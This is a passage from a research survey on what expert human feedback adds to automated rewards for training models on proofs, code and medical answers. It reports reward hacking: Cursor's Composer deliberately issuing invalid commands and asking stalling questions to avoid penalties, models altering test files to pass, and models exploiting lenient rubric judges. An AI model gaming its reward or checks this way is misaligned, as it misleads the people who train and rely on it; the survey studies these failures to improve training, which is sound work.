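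One of the paper's examples shows how a label can be attached to the wrong sentence. The theorem is that among any 1,985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. There are nine primes below 26, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns for which of them have odd exponents in a number's factorisation. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. The proof's fifth step takes n such numbers and repeatedly removes two with the same pattern until at most 512 remain, which gives at least (n − 512)/2 pairs.

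Lean rejected this step, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that it does not justify the count. The argument seems fine in English, though. The formal version probably failed because it listed the pairs by the square roots of their products, and two pairs can share a root. For example, 2 × 8 and 1 × 16 both equal 4². In the English text, this mistake appears only in the sixth step, which is the first step that Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol flagged. The benchmark marks both models wrong.

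If many labels are like this one, they will train a verifier to flag errors too early. On ProcessBench, the verifier flagged a step before the true error 158, 236 and then 379 times at three successive points in a longer training run. The difference in convention could also explain this, and mathematicians could settle the matter by reading a sample of the early flags.

### A few thousand expert labels

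The Open Proof Corpus shows what expert labels can add when collected specifically for proofs. Its 13 judges had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. In four weeks they marked 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect, with help from a language model that pointed out possible problems but gave no verdict. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

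From this, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is roughly 0.904. The estimate assumes that judges err independently. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and sometimes both will have overlooked the same one, so the true error rate is probably somewhat higher.

Training on some of the expert labels, with a reward for matching the human verdict, raised the accuracy of an open 8-billion-parameter model as a judge from 71.3% to 88.1%, by majority vote over five attempts. GPT-5 reached 90.8% without this training. The expert labels thus brought a small model close to the best one available at the time, but the best general model already agreed with the human judges about as often as they agreed with one another.

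The results are different for harder mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral qualifying exam level. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Most language models were too lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, was more balanced, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the invalid ones. When it wrongly rejected a proof, it was nearly always being pedantic, as 94 of the 95 valid proofs it rejected had only minor issues.

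Kong and colleagues then trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations. They scored it by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid ones. The table shows its score as they added each component.

| | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
| Verifier before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
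| Trained to match experts' verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more expert-labelled hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepting a proof only if eight checks all accept it | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Adding more expert labels at first lowered the verifier's score, because the experts had been given mostly flawed proofs and the verifier learned to reject too many. The largest gain came from about 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired by following the experts' suggestions and that other strong models had then checked. Human and machine labour are hard to separate in this result, since the repairs relied on the experts' corrections but did not need their approval. The test set had only 94 proofs, and although these were new to the verifier, the problems may not have been, so its lead over GPT-5.5 could be smaller on other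 tests.

### Auditing a sample

Yang and colleagues tried to use as little expert time as possible. Three language models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the team kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. They divided these into slices by the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof and how that model was prompted. People then checked about 2.5% of each slice over three rounds. The team discarded the whole slice if it fell short in any round.

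Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong too often in 12 of the 30 slices to meet a fairly lenient standard (75% agreement with people in the first round, rising to 90% in the third). In the slices that passed, people agreed with the models' labels 94.3% of the time on average. The audit took under 100 hours, and the researchers estimate that labelling all of their roughly 21,000 training examples by hand would have taken at least 1,200.

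They also compared their verifier with the judge from the Open Proof Corpus, which had started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training labels | Yang and colleagues' test set | Open Proof Corpus test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| About 3,000, all from experts | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| About 21,000, mostly from models, with human audits | 76.8% | 75.7% |

Each verifier did best on the kind of proof it had trained on. The one trained on expert labels did worse than the untrained model on the other test set, while the one trained mainly on machine labels improved on both. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of their data. Training without the range of prompts lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 69.9%, though it also removed two thirds of the examples. Expert labels on a narrow set of proofs can therefore be less useful than mainly machine-made labels on a broad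 set.

Because the method keeps only unanimous verdicts, it discards the proofs on which models disagree, where an expert's opinion would probably be most informative. The averages don't reflect this loss. The finished 8-billion-parameter verifier still accepted about 43% of the flawed proofs in its own test set.

### Partial credit

Marking a solution correct or incorrect is the easiest task for a judge. Olympiad graders instead award up to seven points per problem, and Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do the same in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They took official-style solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, each matched to a deduction in the marking scheme. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions.

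The experts agreed at 0.76 on the weighted version of Cohen's kappa that NVIDIA used for its raters. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Given the reference solution and the marking scheme, all the models scored below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education. Without these aids, the best model scored 0.53. The models tested in most detail, including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are no longer the strongest, and the sample was small, with 48 solutions to six problems. The gap between grading with and without a marking scheme still matters, because a new theorem comes with neither a scheme nor a reference solution.

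These results don't contradict GPT-5's strong performance on the Open Proof Corpus. Deciding whether a proof deserves two points or four is harder than deciding whether it is correct, and the errors in this study were meant to be hard to notice.

The same team also automated the planting of errors by having Claude Opus 4.6 write flawed proofs to match a target mark. Experts graded 50 of these proofs, and their marks agreed with the intended ones at 0.78. When tested on machine-made proofs, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on such proofs improved from 0.02 to 0.35 with the marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without it. The training seems to have taught the model to apply a scheme that people had written, but very little about finding errors unaided.

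### What people still supply

Experts supplied the starting labels for DeepSeek's verifier, the Open Proof Corpus judge and AdvancedMathBench. LeanPRM shows that expert labels are not always necessary, although its small verifier still performed far worse than the large commercial models on the olympiad proofs that people had graded.

Audits are harder to do without, and they take little time. If about 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a random sample of 140 is enough to measure that rate to within five percentage points, however large the dataset is. At the pace of Yang and colleagues' annotators, this would take about 15 hours. The same effort spent on LeanPRM's flagged steps would show whether Opus 5 was right about the 13 in 30. The audit would have to be independent, since another model may make the same mistakes as the one that made the labels.

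If a proof is fully formal, a program such as Lean can check that it proves the statement in the file, so nobody has to check its steps. A person still has to confirm that the statement means what it is supposed to mean, and small mistakes are easy to make. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers, so a careless statement about differences can be true in Lean when the intended one is false.

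OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow together with a machine-checkable version in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that these documents narrowed the claim the company had announced. A proof checker has no access to the announcement, so it can't detect that the proof covers less than the company first claimed.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. People who know the field still had to judge whether the formal definitions capture what physicists and mathematicians mean by the existence of such a theory, because the computer check could not establish this. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026)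 that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The committee's members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, also objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on.

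## What programmers' judgement adds to automated tests

When Lean accepts a proof, the proof covers every case the theorem describes. Software tests give a weaker guarantee, because they run a program only on inputs that somebody thought to try. A programmer who reviews the code can also consider how it will behave on other inputs, whether colleagues will be able to read and change it, whether it fits the rest of the project, and whether it solves the user's actual problem. Training on such judgements could make a model's code more reliable or merely tidier.

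### Three functions that pass the same tests

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the tests try 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. Only 2000 and 2024 are leap years. Each of these conditions passes all four tests:

1. `year in (2000, 2024)`
2. `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`
3. `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

The first condition recognises only the tested years, so it is wrong about 2028. The second works for every year from 1900 to 2099 but is wrong about 2100. The third is the correct rule. All three earn the same reward from the tests, but a reviewer would reject the first at a glance, and one who knows the rule for century years would also reject the second. The reviewer might send back even the third, because Python's standard library already has a function for this.

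Rejecting the first two functions, which are wrong, makes the software more correct, while rejecting the third doesn't change its output. If the training data records only that the reviewer rejected all three, it doesn't show this difference. Better tests could also replace part of the reviewer's work, since adding test cases for 2028 and 2100 would catch both wrong functions.

People sometimes prefer attractive software that doesn't work. *WebCraftBench* (2026) compares automated scores for web applications with human votes between pairs of applications. In one pair, the rater chose an application that looked polished but crashed when used for its main purpose over a plainer one that worked. Other annotators reviewed every vote, but this one stood. Such cases seem to be rare when one application is much better. The automated scores and the votes agreed on 168 of 197 pairs, and among the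 50 pairs whose scores differed most, they disagreed only on the pair described above.

### What people vote for

Programmers often misjudge whether code is correct if they only read it, according to earlier studies cited in *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The paper's voting site therefore runs both answers and lets users try the results before choosing. In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery, and it was hard to tell which was better from the code but obvious after running it. In most cases, language models acting as judges also agreed with people more often when they had the results of running the code. But someone who clicks around a web page for a minute tests only what is visible, and could easily miss a security hole or a fault in how the page saves data.

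Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, compared votes with test results on a much larger scale. They took ratings of 31 models, based on more than 800,000 votes on coding answers at LMArena, a public voting site. They measured how often each model's code passed unit tests and how often it followed an instruction about style or structure that a program could check, such as a maximum line length. A weighted average of the two scores predicted the ratings better than either score alone. On everyday programming tasks, following instructions was the better single predictor by one of their measures, while on contest problems passing tests was better.

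This comparison is between whole models, so it doesn't show how often a voter picked broken code over working code. A model that follows style instructions well may also be better in other ways that voters notice. The study does show that the two goals can conflict. On the everyday tasks, adding five instructions to the prompt lowered the average pass rate by about 6% of its original value, and adding them one at a time in a conversation lowered it by about 9%.

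Some preferences have no bearing on correctness. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 programmers compare 2,944 pairs of Python solutions to the same problems. The paired solutions differed in how efficient, readable or heavily commented they were, or in how far they were split into separate functions. In a separate survey, 25 programmers confirmed that how much these qualities matter depends on the project and the company. A reward that averages many programmers' tastes could therefore make a model worse for a particular team. If the labels mix taste with correctness, the reward could also favour tidy code over working code, as may have happened with the labels from NVIDIA's engineers.

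Models are not yet a safe substitute for programmers on these questions. Mokhova and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose first between two descriptions of a style and then between two pieces of code. Its two choices matched 90% of the time, but apparently because it was choosing by position, since it never chose the same option after they swapped the order.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

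The evaluation organisation METR has compared test results with reviews of code for real software projects. In the first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests that the projects' programmers had written. It passed those tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions and found that none was ready to merge into the project's code.

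Four of the 15 patches had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other problems with code quality. One also got the core function wrong despite passing the tests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair each of the four, about a third of the average time the original programmers had needed for the tasks. The sample is very small, and the reviewers did not work on either project. Both projects have unusually high standards, which a small internal tool might not need.

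The second study, METR (2026), fixed several of these weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests for a correct solution. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues in three of the projects. All but 31 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They did not know who or what had written each patch they reviewed.

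The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge, even after allowing for the maintainers' strictness with human work.

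Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, but said that others broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not properly fix the issue. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in code quality. So reviewers seem to find functional faults that tests miss, although they worked without the projects' usual automatic checks and some of their objections may have been wrong.

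These results don't show that models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR thinks better prompting would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is also well behind current models. The gap between test scores and acceptance seemed to be widening, but this trend was much weaker when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

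Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests from a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, may check for one particular solution when others would work equally well. METR had maintainers review the 31 patches that failed the benchmark's tests, and found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues involved.

### What a merge shows

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although their projects had once accepted all of them. On average, they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being ready, so much of the disagreement was probably over final details. This matters for training as well as for scoring, because a model rewarded only when one maintainer approves its work would often get no reward for patches that were nearly or entirely acceptable.

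Merges in real projects are even harder to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that projects merged 84.3% of pull requests from Claude, 73.5% from Codex and 43% from Devin, after adjusting for when they were submitted. But people choose which tasks to give each agent and often correct its work before merging it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research showing that nearly half of Claude Code's pull requests needed human revision before merging, and that most AI-written pull requests received no human review at all. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge was weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards.

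*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more precise signal called code survival, the share of the lines an agent wrote or changed that remain in the final merged version. If an agent writes 40 lines for one request and 30 remain, its score for that request is 0.75. An agent therefore gets less credit when a programmer rewrites its work before merging. However, code survival is measured at the merge, so it can't capture bugs that users find later.

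Only 4% of the roughly 152,000 pieces of work in their data had a survival score. To make use of the rest, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 mark each piece for up to 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user. They then trained a critic, a model that scores an agent's work, to predict both the features and the outcome. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks predicted real outcomes no better than chance. The critic trained on real work was also useful for choosing among eight attempts at a SWE-bench problem. On problems where the choice could matter, its picks had a success rate up to 15.9 percentage points higher than random picks.

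This is good evidence that records of programmers' decisions can help predict whether code will pass tests. However, much of the signal came from o3's labels, and this gain came from choosing among finished attempts, not from training the agent.

### Accepted suggestions as a reward

A company can collect programmers' judgements without paying raters by recording what its users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts and suggests the user's next edit, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and in 2025 the company described how it trains the model on users' responses to the suggestions.

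Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 20% chance loses 0.05. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The company releases a new version and collects data on it within about two hours, because this training needs responses to the current model.

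The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The model seems mainly to have learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected. That makes it less distracting, but neither figure measures correctness. A suggestion with a bug gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts it without noticing the bug, and a correct one gets a reward of −0.25 if the user rejects it because they had something else in mind.

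Cursor has since used a similar method to train Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit that a user keeps is better evidence of correctness than a key press, because the user has had time to run it. But users usually respond within an hour, which is too soon for many bugs to appear. Cursor also tests each new version on its own evaluations before release to check for serious drops in performance.

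Composer learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems, and they argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test. This is probably true of faults that users notice, but in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters who could run their own tests still accepted many wrong programs.

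### Multiplying two rewards

A developer can keep the tests and add a second reward for code that looks like a programmer's work. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, did this for bug fixing. They trained a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish human-written fixes from the language model's. The reward was

(1 if the fix passes all tests, otherwise 0) × the discriminator's probability that a human wrote it

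A fix that fails the tests gets no reward, however human it looks. Suppose 90% of the model's passing fixes are complete rewrites and 10% are small edits, while human programmers write 10% rewrites and 90% small edits. An ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of human and model fixes would give a rewrite a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1, of being human-written, and a small edit 0.9. The model then gets nine times as much reward for a passing small edit as for a passing rewrite. The discriminator keeps learning as the language model changes, so once the model's mix matches the human one, both kinds get 0.5 and the reward no longer favours small edits.

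The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to fix 22,000 faulty programs from programming contests, using rewards from both tests and the discriminator. On 500 other programs, its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with training on tests alone. The tests-only model usually rewrote the program from scratch, despite an instruction not to, while the model trained on both rewards made edits about as large as people's. Training on the discriminator alone also produced small edits but did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the style of a fix is easier to learn from human examples than its correctness.

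In a second experiment, the discriminator's reward did improve correctness, because the tests were easy to cheat. A small model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code and return the test file unchanged, but the test reward came from running its solution against whatever test file it returned. Models trained on the test reward alone cheated more than 96% of the time at all three strengths of the divergence penalty tested. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Adding the two rewards worked much less well than multiplying them, because a model could still earn the test reward after altering the tests.

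The examples in the puzzle experiment came from OpenAI's o4-mini, not from people, and a tenth of them involved cheating. In the bug-fixing experiment, people had written the examples, but no reviewer compared the model's fixes. A small edit is usually easier to review, though it may leave a badly designed function in place. The experiments show that a developer can add a learned reward for style without losing accuracy, but they don't test reviewers' judgements directly.

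*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by using criteria that people had written. As a coding agent worked on an issue, another model scored several possible next actions on four criteria: following a sound workflow, gaining useful information, planning well and avoiding errors. The agent took the highest-scoring action, and the researchers kept the attempt for training only if the final code passed the tests. An agent trained on 500 such attempts solved more SWE-bench Verified problems than one trained on attempts chosen by tests alone. But the judge could also see the correct patch for each training issue, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the answer rather than from the criteria.

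Both methods follow the advice in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey that recommends basing the main reward on the results of running the code and adding a preference reward only when the code works. Programs can also do part of the reviewer's job. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* describes a reward that combines unit tests with static analysers, which check for security flaws and maintenance problems without running the code.

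### Counting later defects

Tests are the better reward for behaviour that somebody can specify in advance. Reviewers are most useful for untested inputs, misunderstood requests, damage to other parts of a project, and code that will be hard to change. Records of accepted suggestions are mainly useful for teaching a model when to show a suggestion. None of these training experiments followed the code for long enough to show whether training on reviewers' judgements leads to fewer bugs once people use the software.

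A trial could settle this with three copies of one model, trained on the same programming tasks:

- The first copy would earn a reward for passing an ordinary set of tests.
- The second would earn that reward multiplied by a score from experienced reviewers, who would judge correctness and maintainability separately.
- The third would earn a reward for passing the ordinary tests plus extra ones, which the same reviewers would write in the time they had spent judging the second copy's code.

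The third copy is necessary because reviewers' time is expensive, and they might prevent more bugs by writing tests than by giving scores. The researchers would first score all three copies on hidden tests. They would then assign real issues to the copies at random, ask maintainers who had not taken part in the training to review the patches, and count the bugs, reversals and hours of repair over the following year. They should count these for every assigned issue, because counting only merged patches would leave out the work of dealing with rejected ones.

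If 10% of the first copy's issues led to a later bug and reviewers' judgements reduced this to 7% for the second, the trial would need about 1,350 issues per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the second copy had fewer later bugs despite similar scores on the hidden tests, the reviewers would have improved reliability in a way those tests didn't detect. If maintainers merged more of the second copy's patches but the number of later bugs stayed the same, training would only have made the code more acceptable to them.

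## What expert feedback adds in medicine, law and science

A physician who reads a model's advice about a swollen leg can't test it as a programmer tests code, and there is rarely an official answer to compare it with. Two good replies may differ in their questions, their warnings and how soon they recommend seeking care. The result of following the advice may take weeks to appear and will depend on many other things. Legal advice is also hard to check, since the strength of a contract clause may depend on a dispute that never reaches court. Science includes both work that can be checked against a numerical answer, such as a physics exercise, and work that can't, such as a proposed experiment.

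Lay raters can't replace experts, because someone who doesn't know a drug can't tell a wrong dose from a right one. Hiring people with relevant degrees, as NVIDIA did for the science part of HelpSteer3-Preference, should help, but training a model takes far more judgements than experts have time to give. Some developers therefore ask experts to write down what a good answer needs, then have a language model grade answers against those criteria.

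### A physician's judgement as a number

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each worth some number of points. A model decides whether an answer meets each one. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the reward can then be

points earned ÷ points available

An answer also earns points for avoiding a listed fault, so if a fault is worth −7, every answer without it gets 7 points. A rubric with a single criterion, such as matching the answer key, is an ordinary verifiable reward.

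Suppose a user has had chest pain spreading to the left arm for 20 minutes and asks whether it is indigestion. A physician writes four criteria:

- tells the user to call an ambulance now (+10)
- says that this could be a heart attack (+5)
- tells the user to rest until help arrives (+3)
- suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes (−7)

There are 25 points available.

| Answer | Points | Reward |
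|---|---|---|
| Says it could be a heart attack and to call an ambulance | 10 + 5 + 0 + 7 | 0.88 |
| Says the same and to rest, but adds that the user could wait an hour first | 10 + 5 + 3 + 0 | 0.72 |
| Says it could be a heart attack, and to rest and wait an hour | 0 + 5 + 3 + 0 | 0.32 |
| Lists remedies for indigestion | 0 + 0 + 0 + 7 | 0.28 |

The second answer could kill someone who chooses to wait, yet it earns most of the available reward because its good points make up for the dangerous one. If the physician had set the penalty at 20 points, the second answer's reward would have fallen to 0.47 and the first's would have risen to 0.92. The physician's judgement therefore matters both in choosing the criteria and in deciding how many points each is worth.

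### HealthBench and its graders

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, about ten per conversation, and GPT-4.1 marks the replies. GPT-4.1's verdicts matched physicians' with a macro-F1 of 0.709, close to the level of agreement among physicians. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to accuracy on the criteria that an answer meets and on those it doesn't. If answers meet half the criteria and GPT-4.1 wrongly passes as many as it wrongly fails, macro-F1 equals the share of verdicts that agree, so 0.7 would mean disagreement on about three verdicts in ten.

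Later comparisons gave similar results. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 HealthBench judgements that two to five physicians had each labelled. The grader scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, found the reverse on a small subset of 52 cases, where graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 and physicians 0.728. Agreement between physicians was 0.756 on the Japanese material and averaged 0.772 in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark.

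Matching this level of agreement is a low standard for a grader. If each physician gives the best verdict 80% of the time and errs independently, two physicians will agree 68% of the time, but a grader that always gave the best verdict would agree with each of them 80% of the time. The Japanese data show the same effect. The final labels, set after the two physicians' verdicts were reconciled, agreed with the individual physicians at 0.858 and 0.898, compared with 0.756 between the physicians themselves. A grader at 0.70 may therefore still make many mistakes that a careful panel would correct.

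OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its later model o3. Scores from different graders aren't comparable. On the full benchmark, the grader in *MeditronFO* scored one of OpenAI's open models higher than OpenAI had, but on the criteria that several physicians had validated, it scored the model 6.4 points lower.

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional (2026) uses harder tasks from clinical work. According to the abstract on Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmarks, OpenAI also had physicians answer every task for comparison, with unlimited time, web access and a specialist matched to the subject. By May 2026, Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* listed scores of 43.7 for the physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. The top entry, MDIA, scored 62.7.

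Models now beat specialists at meeting criteria that physicians wrote. Their answers may be better, but a rubric also gives more credit to answers that mention more of the listed points, and a busy specialist tends to write only what matters for the case. GPT-5.4 also graded at least the physicians' answers, and it may give higher scores to text like its own.

### Criteria from people and criteria from models

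Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics to train a model, whereas HealthBench uses them for evaluation. Models wrote most of the criteria. GPT-4o read about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria for each. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 16 answers per question, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the criteria, and the scores were used to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

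In the best rubric method, the judge read the criteria and then gave one overall mark. Adding up fixed weights was easier to interpret but worked less well. The main baseline used the same judge to mark answers from 1 to 10 without criteria. Compared with this baseline, the best method achieved relative gains of up to 31% in the HealthBench score and up to 7% in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so a model that had learned to produce answers it marked highly would score well on HealthBench too. GPQA-Diamond is scored against an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of correctness.

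A separate experiment compared human and machine criteria directly. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| A mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the second row, the model that wrote the criteria had the reference answer. A reference answer or a list of criteria alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. The physicians' criteria gave 34.8%, which is 1.1 points below the best machine-written ones, but that difference means little. Training the model to imitate expert answers gave only 20.4%.

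On this evidence, a developer who already has good answers gains nothing from having physicians write the criteria. Experts may still be needed to supply those answers. Gunjal and colleagues treat the reference answers as a proxy for expert supervision, but say they may come from experts or from stronger models, so it is unclear how much experts contributed to the result.

Their published examples also include an apparent mistake that a chemist would have corrected. One science question is about how "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of emulsifiers, affect solubility. The model-written rubric repeats the word and gives 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do, so an answer that pointed out the mistake might lose points.

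The criteria describing faults to avoid were the weak part of the machine-written rubrics. Dropping all of them left the score at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that anticipating a model's most likely or most dangerous mistakes takes human intuition and knowledge of the field, which models may lack when they write criteria.

### More complete and less accurate

Missing faults matter a great deal. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with machine-generated rubrics. They used either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results.

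The weak judge was easy to fool. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured how many of them all three checking models rejected. In medicine this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges made the same kinds of mistake:

- they gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36% of cases);
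- they read in a statement that the answer only implied, or left out (35%);
- they accepted something on the right topic that wasn't the specific claim required (29%).

A weak judge might accept "seek medical help" where the rubric requires an ambulance. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, which is another reason to treat its HealthBench gains with caution.

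The rubrics caused a second problem, which a better judge did not solve. When the three checking models used the medical rubric, they chose the answers of the model trained with the strong judge over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they chose the original's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

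The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on checking that a statement was true or that something harmful was absent. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and harm criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench's physician-written criteria also mostly reward inclusion, but less heavily, with 22.5% of the weight on truth and avoiding harm.

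This resembles the pessimists' prediction, except that it involves completeness rather than persuasiveness. However, the checking models aren't physicians, and they may miss the same errors as the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training setup only once and did not test whether changing the balance of the criteria would prevent the decline. Still, the three checking models preferred the shorter originals, even though language models often favour long answers.

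One remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the model doesn't keep training against the same list. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to study when a model begins to exploit them. Dropping criteria can't add a missing warning about an error, so experts may be most useful for listing the errors that matter. *EvidenceAgentBench* gives some support for this, reporting that penalties for unsupported additions accounted for most of the difference between the leading models on two commercial benchmarks, for pathology reports and clinical-trial documents.

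When some questions in a subject have answer keys, developers can also combine automatic checks for those closed questions with rubrics for open ones. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which this combination worked better than either method alone.

### Yes-or-no principles from written feedback

Experts don't have to write criteria in advance, because a model can extract them from raters' written feedback. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLBFF* with the feedback collected alongside NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 ratings. If a rater wrote that some code needed more comments, DeepSeek-V3 recorded the principle "includes inline comments" with the answer "no", and had to quote the rater's words that supported this.

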